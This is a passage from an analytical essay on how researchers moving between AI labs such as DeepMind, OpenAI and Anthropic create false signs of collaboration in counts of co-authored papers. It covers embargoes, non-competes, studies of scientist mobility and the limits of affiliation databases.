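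None of these replies denies the embargo or specifies how many papers it covers or when the six months begin. If the embargo starts when researchers submit a paper for internal review, part of it may overlap with time they would have spent revising the paper anyway, so it would add less than six months to the lag. The rules could also prevent some papers from being published at all, and those would never be counted.

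The embargo may also affect the exit rate. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline in DeepMind's hiring and retention coincided with the tighter rules, which may have made the lab less attractive to people who wanted to publish. The timing alone does not prove that the rules drove people away, and current and former staff gave Nolan several other reasons, including large pay offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. But if the embargo did push some authors out, it would create false links both by giving people a reason to leave and by giving them more time to do so before publication.

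### An estimate of how many papers would be affected

A simple model shows how the lag and the exit rate combine. It uses four quantities:

- *n* is the number of authors, all of them at DeepMind when they did the work.
- *h* is the yearly rate at which they leave.
- *s* is the share of leavers who go to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.
- *L* is the lag in years.

Each author moves to one of the three rivals at a rate of *h* × *s* per year. The chance that a given author has not done so by release is exp(−*h·s·L*). If the authors decide independently, the chance that none of them has done so is this number multiplied by itself *n* times, or exp(−*n·h·s·L*). The share of papers with at least one author at a rival is therefore:

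1 − exp(−*n·h·s·L*)

For a paper with ten authors, an exit rate of 15%, Zeki's 60% share and a lag of nine months, the exponent is 10 × 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.675, which gives a 49% chance. Adding a full six-month embargo makes the lag 1.25 years and raises the chance to 68%. For a paper with three authors and no embargo, the chance is 18%.

The nine-month lag and the 15% exit rate are both assumptions. No source gives a measured exit rate for DeepMind's researchers, but Nolan reported in 2025 that DeepMind's two-year retention rate was 78%. That implies that about 12% left each year, the same rate as in Zeki's AlphaFold2 count. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) gives 9% attrition among engineers, but that figure covers 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet as a whole.

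Zeki's data allow another estimate of the exit rate. DeepMind's research and engineering staff grew by about 27% a year. When a lab hires two people for each one who leaves, its net growth equals its departures, so 27% growth would mean that 27% of staff left each year. At the earlier ratio of 12:1, net growth is 11 times departures, so the exit rate would be about 2.5%. The growth figure is an average over several years in which the ratio changed widely, so the average exit rate could be almost anywhere between 2.5% and 27%. If growth had slowed to 15% by 2026, a ratio of 2:1 would give exactly the assumed exit rate of 15%.

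The table shows how much the choice matters.

| Yearly exit rate | Where it comes from | Ten authors, nine months | Ten authors, fifteen months | Three authors, nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Financial Times count of AlphaFold authors | 24% | 36% | 8% |
| 9% | Engineers at 12 large technology companies | 33% | 49% | 11% |
| 12% | SignalFire's DeepMind retention; Zeki's AlphaFold2 count | 42% | 59% | 15% |
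| 15% | Assumption | 49% | 68% | 18% |
| 27% | Zeki's growth figure with a ratio of 2:1 | 70% | 87% | 31% |

Most of the measured rates are below 15%, so 49% may be somewhat high for a typical paper from the past few years, though it could be too low for work on large language models. Among the people Zeki recorded leaving DeepMind, 19.2% specialised in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Zeki's published figures omit these specialists' share of existing staff, so their exit rate can't be calculated. But the difference does mean that DeepMind was losing expertise in the field where the embargo applies.

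The 60% share also leaves out people who start companies. David Silver, who led several of DeepMind's game-playing projects, left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence. In August Vinyals, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le left to start Discovery Loop. Treating every destination as a rival would set *s* to 1 and raise the ten-author figure from 49% to 68% without any embargo. That is too broad, since some people who leave go to universities or retire, but counting startups as rivals would give a figure between 49% and 68%.

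At the same rates, a report with 100 contributors has a more than 99% chance of including someone who has moved to a rival. An analyst who looked up every contributor's employer at release would therefore find apparent cooperation in almost every large model report.

### Non-compete terms delay the visible move

In the model, people start at a rival as soon as they leave DeepMind, but the lab's non-compete terms can prevent that. Al-Sibai's *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around* relays a Business Insider report that some British employees had to wait six months, and a smaller number up to a year. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* adds that the year-long terms applied to some senior researchers and that the clauses affected people working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

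In a statement quoted in TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*, a Google spokesperson said that the company's contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used non-competes "selectively". The company did not say how many people the non-competes covered.

A count would have to treat the two arrangements in the reports differently. An author on paid garden leave is still a DeepMind employee. But a non-compete clause can also apply after employment ends, and an author waiting out such a clause has no employer and, like Ilya Sutskever between OpenAI and his startup, may have no affiliation to record.

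Either way, if the wait lasts *g* years, only people who resigned at least *g* years before release can have started at the new lab by then. The formula then uses *L* − *g* in place of *L*, or zero if *g* is greater than *L*. The next table applies this to ten authors at an exit rate of 15%, assuming all ten have the same terms.

| Lag | No wait | Six-month wait | Twelve-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
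| Nine months | 49% | 20% | 0% |
| Fifteen months, with the embargo | 68% | 49% | 20% |

A six-month non-compete therefore cancels the effect of a six-month embargo on the count, although both keep information from DeepMind's competitors. The real figure should lie between the first column and the other two, because Google says it applies its non-compete clauses selectively.

Non-competes are unenforceable in California, where Google has its headquarters. Suppose two DeepMind coauthors, one in London and one in Mountain View, resign on the same day to join Anthropic. If their paper comes out three months later, the Californian may count as an Anthropic employee while the Londoner, held back by a non-compete, still counts as a DeepMind one. Judged by affiliations at release, the paper would then look like a collaboration between the two labs, even though both coauthors had made the same move.

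### When colleagues leave together

The calculations so far treat each departure as a separate decision, which does not fit the summer of 2026. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. Two days later, according to Axios, Jumper said he was going to Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on June 24 that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel planned to follow Jumper there. Neither had formally announced a move yet, according to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026).

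All three had worked on AlphaFold2. Earlier in 2026, Jumper and Adler had also both moved to a Google AI coding team called "Code Strike". Their departures were probably related. Hurd told Nolan that more people were leaving to start something of their own and "bringing some of their friends with them". The four founders of Discovery Loop fit that description.

As with OpenAI's Superalignment team, group moves concentrate the false links on fewer papers. At the assumed rates, a ten-author paper has an average of 0.675 authors at a rival after nine months. If people always left in threes, and each trio shared a paper and joined the same lab, that average would stay the same, but a paper would lose people only a third as often. The exponent would fall from 0.675 to 0.225, and the share of affected papers would fall from 49% to 20%, or from 68% to 31% with the embargo.

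If three movers were on one paper instead of three different papers, false links would fall by about a fifth in a count of author pairs and by more than half in a count of shared papers. One mover on a ten-author paper creates 1 × 9 = 9 author pairs, so three movers on three such papers create 27. Three movers on one ten-author paper create 3 × 7 = 21. Institution pairs fall from three to one.

The real effect is probably smaller than this extreme case, because people who leave together are not always working on the same project. Adler had been working on coding and Pritzel on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. A DeepMind spokesperson also told Scientific American, for *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, that many of the team members' moves had happened more than a year earlier. New papers by the three could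 well have had different coauthors.

If all three have started at Anthropic, an analyst who uses current affiliations will count at least 3 × 16 = 48 author pairs between Anthropic and DeepMind on the AlphaFold2 paper, since Zeki found 16 of its authors still at DeepMind. AlphaFold2 won an international test of protein prediction in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

### Papers released since the departures

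No paper released between June and early December 2026 is yet known to name Jumper, Adler or Pritzel as an author alongside DeepMind colleagues, so there is no example of how DeepMind lists their affiliations now that they have moved. It could use a footnote, as OpenAI did for Leike on two papers, or print the new employer, as the Codex paper did.

Two of Google's model reports from that summer suggest that the question may not arise for its largest projects. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026), a July report on Google's openly available models, lists its contributors alphabetically without individual employers. Adler is not on the list. Readers can't tell from such a list whether a contributor has left Google, but a program that counts shared papers would also find no rival lab to record.

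*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Knutsen, Prutianova et al., 2026), about another model in the Gemma family, comes closer to a test case. It came out in August, the month Dean and Vinyals left for Discovery Loop, and names both among its ten sponsors. It does not list individuals' employers either. The sponsors appear in the contributions and acknowledgements section, so whether they count as authors is debatable. If an analyst included them and assigned Dean and Vinyals to Discovery Loop, the two would form 16 author pairs with the other eight sponsors alone, even though none of those pairs would reflect work by Discovery Loop.

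Hassabis is another of the sponsors. On August 5, Alphabet announced that he was giving up his main managerial role at DeepMind (Cai, *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, Reuters). He became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. A database that lists Alphabet and Google DeepMind as separate institutions could therefore link them through Hassabis, although he still holds a post at the lab.

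The lack of papers by Jumper, Adler and Pritzel is weak evidence that none are coming. Under the assumed nine-month lag, work Jumper finished in June 2026 would appear around March 2027, or September 2027 with the embargo. All three worked in London, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), so non-compete terms may apply to them, but none of the reports on their departures covers this. A twelve-month term starting in June 2026 would still bind Jumper in March 2027. By September it would have expired, and a paper listing his employer at the time of release would link DeepMind to Anthropic.

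## What large studies of mobile scientists found

The estimates for Google DeepMind rest on assumed departure rates, and most of the other evidence on AI labs comes from individual papers. Studies of academic scientists use far larger samples, one of which includes more than half a million recorded job moves. They report how often a paper counts as shared only because one author lists two addresses, and how many old co-authors people keep after a move. None of these studies covers papers shared by AI labs, so their figures cannot be applied directly to them, but some of the same errors occur in both settings.

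### Collaboration between people and between institutions

*Studying co-authorship network dynamics throughout geographical trajectories of researchers* (Bernela and Milard, 2016) uses Katz and Martin's 1997 definition of research collaboration as researchers working together towards "the common goal of producing new scientific knowledge". By this definition, the people who wrote the Codex paper collaborated, regardless of who employed them when it came out, but this does not settle whether two institutions collaborated.

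Schlager, Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research*, discuss the case of a researcher who holds posts at a university department and a hospital and lists both on a paper. They quote the view that such a paper often reflects an agreement between the institutions to share a researcher. On that view, the institutions have cooperated even if the paper has only one author and no two people have collaborated.

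A job move is the reverse case. Ben, Ana and Chloe worked together, but North lost Ben to South and never agreed to share him. A university doctor's two posts are therefore better evidence of an arrangement between employers than the two company names in the Codex footnote, although a database may store both in the same way.

In *Towards a Global Scientific Brain*, Sugimoto, Robinson-Garcia and Costas (2016) tracked authors' addresses on papers from 2003 to 2015 and treated an author with addresses in two countries as a sign of mobility. Other studies can count the same record as cooperation.

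### How often the link depends on one person

The clearest estimate comes from a study of Russian papers. In *How "international" is international research collaboration?*, Gök and Karaulova (2023) examined 39,448 English-language papers from 2015 with at least one Russian address. Of these, 14,476 also had a foreign address and so counted as international. About 3,000 of the international papers (21%) counted only because someone listed employers both in Russia and abroad. None of those papers had both an author based only in Russia and an author based only in another country.

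Gök and Karaulova also checked who funded the work. More than 60% of these papers acknowledged foreign funding and 35% Russian funding. They inferred that the research probably took place outside Russia and that the foreign post was more likely the author's main one. Funding notes could help with AI papers in the same way, as the acknowledgements in the Codex paper did, but a lab that funds its own research has less reason to say so.

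A further 15.9% of the international papers were written entirely by people with Russian names, some living in Russia and some abroad. Most Russian-speaking researchers abroad are first-generation migrants, so many of these papers probably had both emigrants and people who had stayed in Russia as authors. Because they did work in different countries, excluding everyone with a past in Russia would remove real international papers along with the doubtful ones. The method relies on names, not career histories, so it can't show which authors had once been colleagues.

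Kuan, Chen and Huang (2024), in *Dubious cross-national affiliations obscure the assessment of international research collaboration*, reached a slightly higher figure for papers published from 2012 to 2021 that linked two countries among the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Australia. At least 27% of these papers had affiliations that gave no clear evidence of substantial collaboration. The share may exceed 60% for science papers linking the United Kingdom and Australia.

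Some of the papers classed as dubious may describe real joint projects that their address lines don't show, so 27% is a minimum for papers with poor evidence of cooperation, not for papers without cooperation. If the share can more than double from one pair of countries to another, an average across all AI labs would be a bad guide to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff overlap so much.

Schlager and colleagues tried to separate lasting multiple affiliations from temporary ones. They collected papers from 2013 to 2023 on which an author listed two or more Austrian organisations, and recorded a link for each pair, so an author who listed three organisations produced three links. This gave 44,298 links. They kept a link only if the same author listed the same pair again at least two years later, which removed about a third of the links and left 29,881.

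They chose the two-year gap to filter out short visits, sabbaticals and brief periods between jobs. The discarded third therefore includes job changes, which they do not count separately, and some real but short arrangements. An author who first listed two employers in 2022 could not meet the two-year requirement, because the data ended in 2023. Links involving companies were often short-lived.

In *A spatial-institutional analysis of researchers with multiple affiliations*, Yegros-Yegros, Capponi and Frenken (2021) used a similar test in the Netherlands, explicitly to distinguish people with two lasting posts from people who had changed jobs. Authors had to report the same combination of employers in both 2016 and 2018.

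The test would work on Codex. If a database assigned Jared Kaplan to both OpenAI and Anthropic, the test would remove the link unless he listed the same pair again two years later, which he had no reason to do. But it would also remove Paul Christiano's double post at Berkeley and OpenAI in 2016, which was real but too short to pass.

| Study | What it counted | Share in doubt | Why the share is not a rate for job moves |
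|---|---|---|---|
| Gök and Karaulova | 14,476 international papers from Russia, 2015 | 21% | It counts people with two addresses, whether or not they had moved |
| Kuan and colleagues | Papers linking pairs of four countries, 2012–2021 | At least 27% | It counts weak evidence of several kinds |
| Schlager and colleagues | 44,298 links between Austrian organisations, 2013–2023 | 33% | It includes visits, sabbaticals and short real appointments |

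Double addresses have also become more common. Schlager and colleagues cite earlier research in which the share of articles with an author who listed a double address rose from 14.7% in 2001 to 32.5% in 2018. A count of shared papers could therefore rise for years because individuals were listing more employers. This would be a bigger problem for a study of universities than for one of rival AI labs.

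### Why the percentages do not transfer to AI labs

There are good reasons not to use 21% to 33% as a rough guide for lowering the count of papers shared by AI labs.

Universities and hospitals often share staff. Direct competitors have much less reason to, so two rival labs listed beside one name are more likely to mean a job move. The arrangements that account for much of the 21% in Russia should therefore be rare between OpenAI and Anthropic. The academic figures mostly measure staff sharing, which AI labs seldom do, and include no separate count of job moves like those on the Codex paper.

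The share of joint papers explained by moves depends even more on how much two institutions really cooperate. Let *m* be the number of papers that look shared only because someone moved, and *r* the number the institutions really produced together. The share is then *m*/(*m* + *r*). If two universities have *m* = 20 and *r* = 180, moves explain 10% of their shared papers. If two rival labs also have *m* = 20 but only five real joint papers, the share is 80%, although their researchers changed jobs no more often.

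A few leftover projects can therefore account for most of the papers shared by companies that seldom publish together. This is a reason to expect such projects to make up a larger share of joint papers among AI labs than among universities, but estimating that share would require a full list of the labs' joint papers and a dated work history for each author.

The claim that job moves explain *many* papers shared by AI labs therefore rests on individual cases. Codex, Jan Leike's last OpenAI papers and the estimate for DeepMind show that the error happens and can be large. These cases aren't a random sample, and some came to attention because a well-known person had left, so they can't be used to estimate the percentage of shared papers that job moves explain.

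### What happens to old co-authors after a move

Evidence from universities shows that many collaborations continue after a scientist changes jobs, so a later paper with former colleagues may be new work rather than an old project.

*Dynamics of scientific collaboration networks due to academic migrations* (Paraskevopoulos, Boldrini and colleagues, 2021) has the largest sample, with 84,141 authors who had moved at least once. The study compared each person's co-authors at one institution with those at the next. On average, about 30% of the old co-authors remained co-authors after a move. This was roughly two people per move, and they made up about 20% of the new group.

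The share of co-authors that researchers kept after a move varied widely around the average. Researchers whose group of co-authors grew after the move kept 36% of their old ones. Those whose group shrank kept only about 14%, who made up around 36% of the smaller group. Moves later in a career also tended to break more ties.

Some of the 30% may come from leftover papers. Suppose Ben had already published with Ana while both were at North. If their second paper, also finished at North, comes out with Ben listed at South, Ana counts as a co-author he kept after moving, even if they have not worked together since he left. Paraskevopoulos and colleagues dated each move by the affiliations printed on papers, so they could not distinguish a leftover paper from a new project.

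Printed affiliations also made some authors appear to move when they had not. The data contained 561,389 moves, or nearly seven per author. About 61% of them came just before or after a stay of less than six months. Paraskevopoulos and colleagues suggest that these short stays could come from authors with several employers or from papers that appeared late under an old address.

A paper published late can make one move look like three. Suppose a researcher moves from A to B in January and publishes under B in March. A delayed paper comes out under A in April, followed by another under B in May. The program records a move to B, a move back to A and a second move to B, but only the first happened. A rule that drops every move next to a short stay removes all three, including the real one.

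OpenAI's practice of listing authors under their old employers could cause such a program to record moves that never happened. If Leike had published under Anthropic's name before the sparse autoencoder paper appeared in its conference proceedings, the program would record that he had returned to OpenAI for a while.

Paraskevopoulos and colleagues also dropped every paper with more than 26 authors, because they doubted that such a list reflected meaningful collaboration. This rule would exclude Codex, which has 58 authors, and so remove its 212 false pairs, but it would also exclude any real joint project over the limit.

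Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, avoided the dating problem by using annual staff lists from American research universities. They recorded a move only when none of a professor's employers in one year still employed them the next. They found 12,207 moves by 11,535 professors between 2011 and 2020 and linked these to publication records from OpenAlex. Their main comparisons of output also included more than 200,000 professors who did not move.

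One study measured the share of each professor's co-authors in a given year who had never published with that professor before. After a move, that share rose by roughly two percentage points, peaking about three years later. For a professor with 20 co-authors a year, that is about 0.4 more new co-authors a year. The share was already slightly higher four years before the move, so part of the increase may reflect a stage of life when people look for new collaborators anyway.

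The small rise is consistent with old working relationships surviving a move, but Yan and Ni did not track individual ties. A co-author who is not new could be a former colleague, a friend from graduate school or someone who moved at the same time. Publication counts also stayed within about 5% of each professor's earlier trend. Papers begun at the old university and published after the move may help explain why there was no gap.

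Bernela and Milard studied the same question in much greater detail, but for only two chemists, whom they call Sophie and Arnaud. Both worked in the same laboratory in Toulouse and had published more than 300 papers. Sophie had built her career in Toulouse, while Arnaud had worked in Italy, the United States and two French cities. Bernela and Milard matched the chemists' papers to their CVs and interviewed each chemist for about eight hours about how each collaboration had started.

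Arnaud had 1,022 co-authorships, counting a person once for each shared paper. About 97 of these (9.5%) were with people at places where he had previously worked. The table also implies that around 18 of his 325 co-authors were at a place he had already left when they first published with him. Some of those papers could have come from projects he hadn't finished when he left, and others from new projects with people he had known there.

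Arnaud's relationships with co-authors lasted 5.0 years on average and Sophie's 6.1, counting only co-authors who published with them in more than one year. More than half of each chemist's co-authors appeared only once. Bernela and Milard suggest that frequent moves may weaken ties, which take effort to maintain, though Arnaud also changed subject more often than Sophie. The averages include the years before a move, so they do not show how long a tie lasts afterwards.

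Roughly three in ten academic co-authors keep collaborating with a scientist who changes jobs, and some of these collaborations last for years. It is still unclear from this evidence how long the typical former colleague remains a co-author after the move.

Collaborations probably end more abruptly when a researcher changes AI labs than when a professor changes universities. A professor can often take students, grants and a research programme along. Someone who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic leaves behind the models, data and computing power, and the new employer may not want them to help a competitor. If so, a paper that a recent mover shares with former colleagues is more likely to come from work done before the move than it would be in a university. There are exceptions. John Schulman worked on Anthropic's model-specification study, and at least some of its data was collected months after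 he had left the company.

Interviews like these may be a better way to settle doubtful cases. Bernela and Milard were able to ask Arnaud when and how a project began. An analyst could similarly ask Kaplan whether he kept working on Codex while at Anthropic, which the footnote leaves uncertain. Interviewing would be slow for thousands of papers, but rival labs share few enough that an analyst could try it for the important ones.

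### Whether joint work comes before the move

Leike joined OpenAI after writing a paper with its researchers. If that sequence is common, a researcher's move between two labs may be evidence that the labs had already cooperated, and a careless correction for job moves would remove that evidence.

*The role of professional networks and institutional prestige* (Rottenkolber, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the general idea on 172,000 authors with papers from 1996 to 2020. The researchers looked at each person's first move between institutions, usually around the time of a first postdoctoral or faculty job. They mapped where the person's co-authors, and those co-authors' own co-authors, worked in the year before the move.

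They measured the strength of a scientist's personal tie to a university as the share of people in this extended network who are there. If five of the 50 people in the network are at one university, the tie has a strength of 5/50, or 0.1. They also measured how much the scientist's current institution already published with each possible destination, and then estimated how the two kinds of tie related to the destination people chose.

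Scientists were more likely to move to an institution if they had either kind of tie to it, and the association was larger for personal ties. When a scientist had only one kind of tie, the chance of moving there rose noticeably only if that tie was among the strongest fifth. When both kinds were present, the chance rose more steadily as the ties got stronger.

These results can be consistent with those of Bernela and Milard, because the two studies calculate different shares. Bernela and Milard found that only 0.4% of Arnaud's co-authorships were with people at places he would later join, and concluded that collaboration did not foreshadow his moves. That is a share of all his co-authorships, most of which had nothing to do with changing jobs, and it amounts to about four co-authorships with perhaps two people. Rottenkolber and colleagues start from the chosen destination and ask whether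 the scientist had any connection there, and a couple of people can be enough to count.

Arnaud's move to Toulouse shows that the definition of a location can also hide whether the move or the collaboration came first. He spent 2003 and 2004 there on secondment from his university in Dijon, formed new collaborations and then took a permanent post. Because he was already working in Toulouse, those co-authors counted as colleagues at his current location rather than a future one. Someone studying only permanent jobs would have said that the collaborations came before the move.

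Rottenkolber and colleagues do not claim that joint papers cause moves. A talented researcher may attract both co-authors and job offers, and someone with a large network is more likely to know a person at any given destination. The study also left out people who never moved, so its models describe where movers went but can't show whether a joint paper makes someone more likely to leave.

Rottenkolber and colleagues studied only first moves, so their data don't cover a move like Leike's to OpenAI, which came well into his career. Among the researchers they studied, those who had been publishing for longer were more likely to go somewhere with no existing tie. Highly ranked institutions also relied less on ties when recruiting. If leading AI labs behave like prestigious universities, they may hire many people who have never written anything with their staff.

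Since ties often exist before a move, an analyst should not discard a person's earlier papers because of their later jobs. The shared-employer check has to include only jobs held up to the date of the work. Checking whole careers would be most likely to remove joint papers where cooperation had gone well enough for one lab to hire someone from the other.

### Knowledge that reaches the former employer

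A serious argument for keeping job moves in the count is that people take knowledge with them. They may also keep talking to their former colleagues, which would connect two companies that had no connection before.

Patents are dated and cite earlier inventions, so researchers have used them to trace how knowledge spreads when inventors move. In *Gone but not forgotten*, Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) found that knowledge flows to the places inventors had left were about 50% greater than if the inventors had never lived there. For example, an inventor whose new work would otherwise be cited ten times by inventors in a city could expect about fifteen citations after having lived there.

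The extra citations come from the place the inventor left, so they can't result from the inventor working nearby. Agrawal and colleagues attribute them to social relationships that last after people separate, with institutional links accounting for a large part of the effect. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2011) later did similar research on leading medical scientists who changed jobs.

The nearest comparison with AI labs is the semiconductor industry. Rosenkopf and Corredoira (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that after a chip company lost an employee to another firm, it became more likely to cite that firm's patents.

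*Should auld acquaintance be forgot* studies the company that loses an engineer because the company that hires one gains both skills and contacts, and later citations could come from either. The former employer has lost the engineer's skills. If it nevertheless learns more from the new employer, the paper argues, the likely explanation is that people at the two companies are still in contact.

The InstructGPT paper fits this pattern by citing Amanda Askell's work at Anthropic, but the citation can't show that her old friendships mattered, because anyone at OpenAI could have read that work.

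A working-paper version of *Gone But Not Forgotten*, by Agrawal and colleagues, found that ties formed by working in the same place mattered most across different technical fields, where knowledge is harder to pass on in other ways. Such ties may therefore have less effect between AI labs. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the same field, attend the same conferences and read each other's preprints, so former colleagues may add little to what they already know about published work. Former colleagues could matter much more for unpublished methods, which patent and paper citations would miss.

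A citation also requires no agreement between the two employers. A chip company can learn from a rival's patent against the rival's wishes, and a lab can lose an employee who knows how its models work and gain nothing in return. These studies are evidence that knowledge moves with people and sometimes flows back, but not that the employers decided to work together.

### When to remove moves from a count

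Whether a move distorts the count or belongs in it depends on what the analyst wants to know.

A count of cooperation between institutions should exclude links created only by an author's move. The Codex paper should therefore add nothing to the count, even if the four people who left took valuable knowledge to their new company. Keeping the 212 author pairs because knowledge also travels through people would treat evidence of hiring as evidence of cooperation.

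The correction should remove only the false link and keep the person's other work. Suppose Ben and Ana begin a new project a year after he joins South, and both employers allow it. Their former friendship may explain why they chose each other, but the paper belongs in the count because Ben is now doing the work at South. An analyst might reasonably mark it as a weaker case than a project between people with no shared past, particularly if neither company has said anything about it.

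A job move may lead to real cooperation between the labs later. That cooperation leaves its own evidence, such as a project dated after the move or a public agreement, and can be counted from that date. Removing moves from the count could hide how the cooperation began, but there is still no need to add an older project that one lab had completed alone.

An analyst studying how knowledge travels between labs should include job moves, which are one of the main channels, but should record them separately because a count of shared papers measures them badly. If the analyst used affiliations at release, Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic would add at least 15 author pairs between the two labs across three papers, although only one person changed jobs once. A colleague who moved on the same day with no unfinished paper might have carried just as much knowledge but would add no author pairs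 to the count.

Publication delays such as DeepMind's embargo would also distort the result, because they add apparent links between labs without passing any more knowledge to a rival. They may even keep some knowledge private for longer.

Staff records are a better source for counting job moves. Yan and Ni's method, which uses annual lists of who works where, would record each move once, whether or not a paper followed. Zeki's data on people leaving DeepMind are a rough equivalent for AI labs. An analyst could then compare joint projects, moves in each direction and citations for every pair of labs. OpenAI and Anthropic might have few joint projects but many moves between them, a difference that a single total of shared papers would hide.

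## How to date affiliations, tested on every case

Yan and Ni had annual staff lists that showed where each professor worked. AI labs publish nothing similar, so an analyst has to piece careers together from papers, databases, researchers' profiles and news reports. These sources record different affiliations, and most depend on what an author chose to print or enter.

### Which employer each record stores

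| Record | Employer it usually gives | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Title page of a preprint | Whatever the authors printed | Movers may print either lab, and later versions may differ |
| OpenAlex, record of a paper | The printed text, matched to institutions | Missing text, wrong matches and a limit of 100 authors |
| OpenAlex, profile of an author | Employers on the author's papers, by year of publication | A delayed paper makes an old job look recent |
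| Scopus | The printed employer, matched to its own list of institutions | It may group labs differently from OpenAlex |
| Semantic Scholar | The printed employer, where it has one | Less complete records |
| Google Scholar | The employer a researcher types into a profile | No dates, and a new entry replaces the old one |
| ORCID, a register of researchers | Jobs that researchers enter, often with dates | Many entries are blank, and most papers have no link to them |
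| OpenReview, a peer-review website | Jobs with start and end years | Months are optional, and older jobs may be missing |
| LinkedIn and similar sites | Jobs with start and end months | People report their own jobs and may update them late |

Many affiliations are missing from the data, regardless of job moves. For *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal collected 127,065 AI papers from the preprint site arXiv. The site's summary pages have no structured affiliations, so the researchers looked up each paper in OpenAlex and, if it wasn't there, took the affiliations from the paper's web version. A language model then classified the papers as academic, industry, mixed or unknown, using email addresses when the affiliations were inconclusive. In total, 40,862 papers remained unknown, between 28% and 37% of each year's papers.

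Maganur and Kejriwal based their random reassignment of these papers on a hand-checked sample of 50 from each year. In the 2025 sample, 30% had both academic and industry authors. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%, or about 2,800 to 7,000 of that year's 16,462 unknown papers.

Random assignment is tolerable for estimating totals of a common kind of paper, but it would not work for papers shared by rival labs. If one unknown paper in 1,000 linked two rivals, a sample of 50 would contain no such papers 95% of the time, and the analyst would then assign none to that group. Random assignment also can't show which papers link which labs, so someone has to look up the doubtful ones individually.

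OpenAlex at least makes that possible, because it keeps the printed affiliation text. But it stores only a paper's first 100 authors, according to its documentation page *Authorships*. Google lists the contributors to its Gemma 4 report alphabetically, and if a list like that had more than 100 names, the limit would drop the people whose surnames come last in the alphabet.

The matched institutions are less reliable than the text. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, describe a record in which the program combined an author's affiliation with organisations from the funding section and others that seemed unrelated, including a South Korean pharmaceutical company. A similar error on the Codex paper could make Microsoft, which Chen and colleagues thanked for computing support, appear to be an author's employer. Borrego and Urbano also found eight incorrect past institutions on one of their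 own OpenAlex profiles and 11 on the other.

Affiliations with new labs are especially hard to identify. OpenAlex says its matching model was last trained in April 2023 and cannot by itself recognise institutions added since then. A monthly set of rules and a second matching program have to identify companies as new as Thinking Machines Lab.

According to its *Overview*, OpenAlex computes author profiles from papers and takes the "last known" institution from the most recent one, so a profile is not an independent job history either. If the April 2025 conference version of the sparse autoencoder paper had been Jan Leike's newest work, his profile would have listed him at OpenAI eleven months after he left. Profiles also cover only about the last ten years, so Dario Amodei's time at Google in 2016 may soon disappear from his.

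Scopus, a subscription database, fills some of the gaps. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that missing affiliation data in OpenAlex was a prominent reason some links between papers and institutions appeared only in Scopus. The two databases also group institutions differently, so one could list Google Brain and DeepMind as a single institution and the other could list them as two, even if both contained the same printed affiliations.

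Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar are probably less useful. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024) cites a comparison of eight free databases by Delgado-Quirós and Ortega, who found both to be less accurate and less complete than OpenAlex. They compared publication records in general, though, not only affiliations.

In any history built from papers, a second job can also look like a move. Leiden Madtrics' *Where do scholars move?* describes a study that used another database, Dimensions, and counted researchers as mobile if they had more than one institution between 2015 and 2018. This count could not separate movers from people who held two posts. It may also have missed some movers, because Dimensions did not always connect all of a person's papers.

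OpenReview may be the best public source of dated job histories for AI researchers. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, requires every author to have an up-to-date OpenReview profile and may reject papers from those who do not. The job history on each profile is public and should include part-time consulting and sabbaticals.

Conferences collect these job histories to stop people from reviewing their colleagues' papers, so they need only recent jobs. ICML asks for at least the last three years. It also tells researchers to enter most internships as personal relationships, so an internship like Paul Christiano's at OpenAI in 2016 might not appear in a researcher's job history.

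The dates in a job history may not be exact enough. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, requires the start and end years of each past job, but not the months. Amodei was at Google when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016 and at OpenAI by the end of August. A history that gives only years would put both jobs in 2016 and would not show which lab employed him in June.

Matching a researcher's career to the right papers also adds uncertainty. Yan and Ni linked professors to their OpenAlex profiles by comparing names, institutions and subjects, and kept matches they were confident in for about 81% of the professors. An analyst who traces a few dozen lab researchers by hand can do better, but a program that traces thousands may not.

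### What publishers tell authors who have moved

Publishers' rules conflict with one another, so they are less help than they should be in interpreting the printed employer. Palgrave Macmillan, which applies rules from its parent company, Springer Nature, asks authors in its *Editorial Policies* to give "the institution where the majority of their work was done". Authors who have moved may add a current address. On the same page, the publisher asks authors to make sure their affiliations "are current", which could lead some to print the new employer first.

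Cambridge University Press's *Author affiliations* takes a similar position on research papers, because the institution where the research took place shares responsibility for it and its name helps the publisher check funding information. Authors who have moved may list their new employer, but Cambridge prefers them to mention it in the acknowledgements.

IOP Publishing has nearly the opposite rule. In *Affiliations*, it asks for the "current institutional affiliations of all authors" and lets them use the acknowledgements to explain where they did the work. The Codex paper would have 212 author pairs between OpenAI and Anthropic under IOP's rule, but none under Palgrave Macmillan's rule for the primary affiliation.

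AI conferences may leave more of this choice to authors. The ICML (2025) template specifies how to number and format affiliations, but not which employer to list after a move. Labs also release many papers as preprints before any publisher's rule applies. This may be why OpenAI's papers could handle the same situation in several ways.

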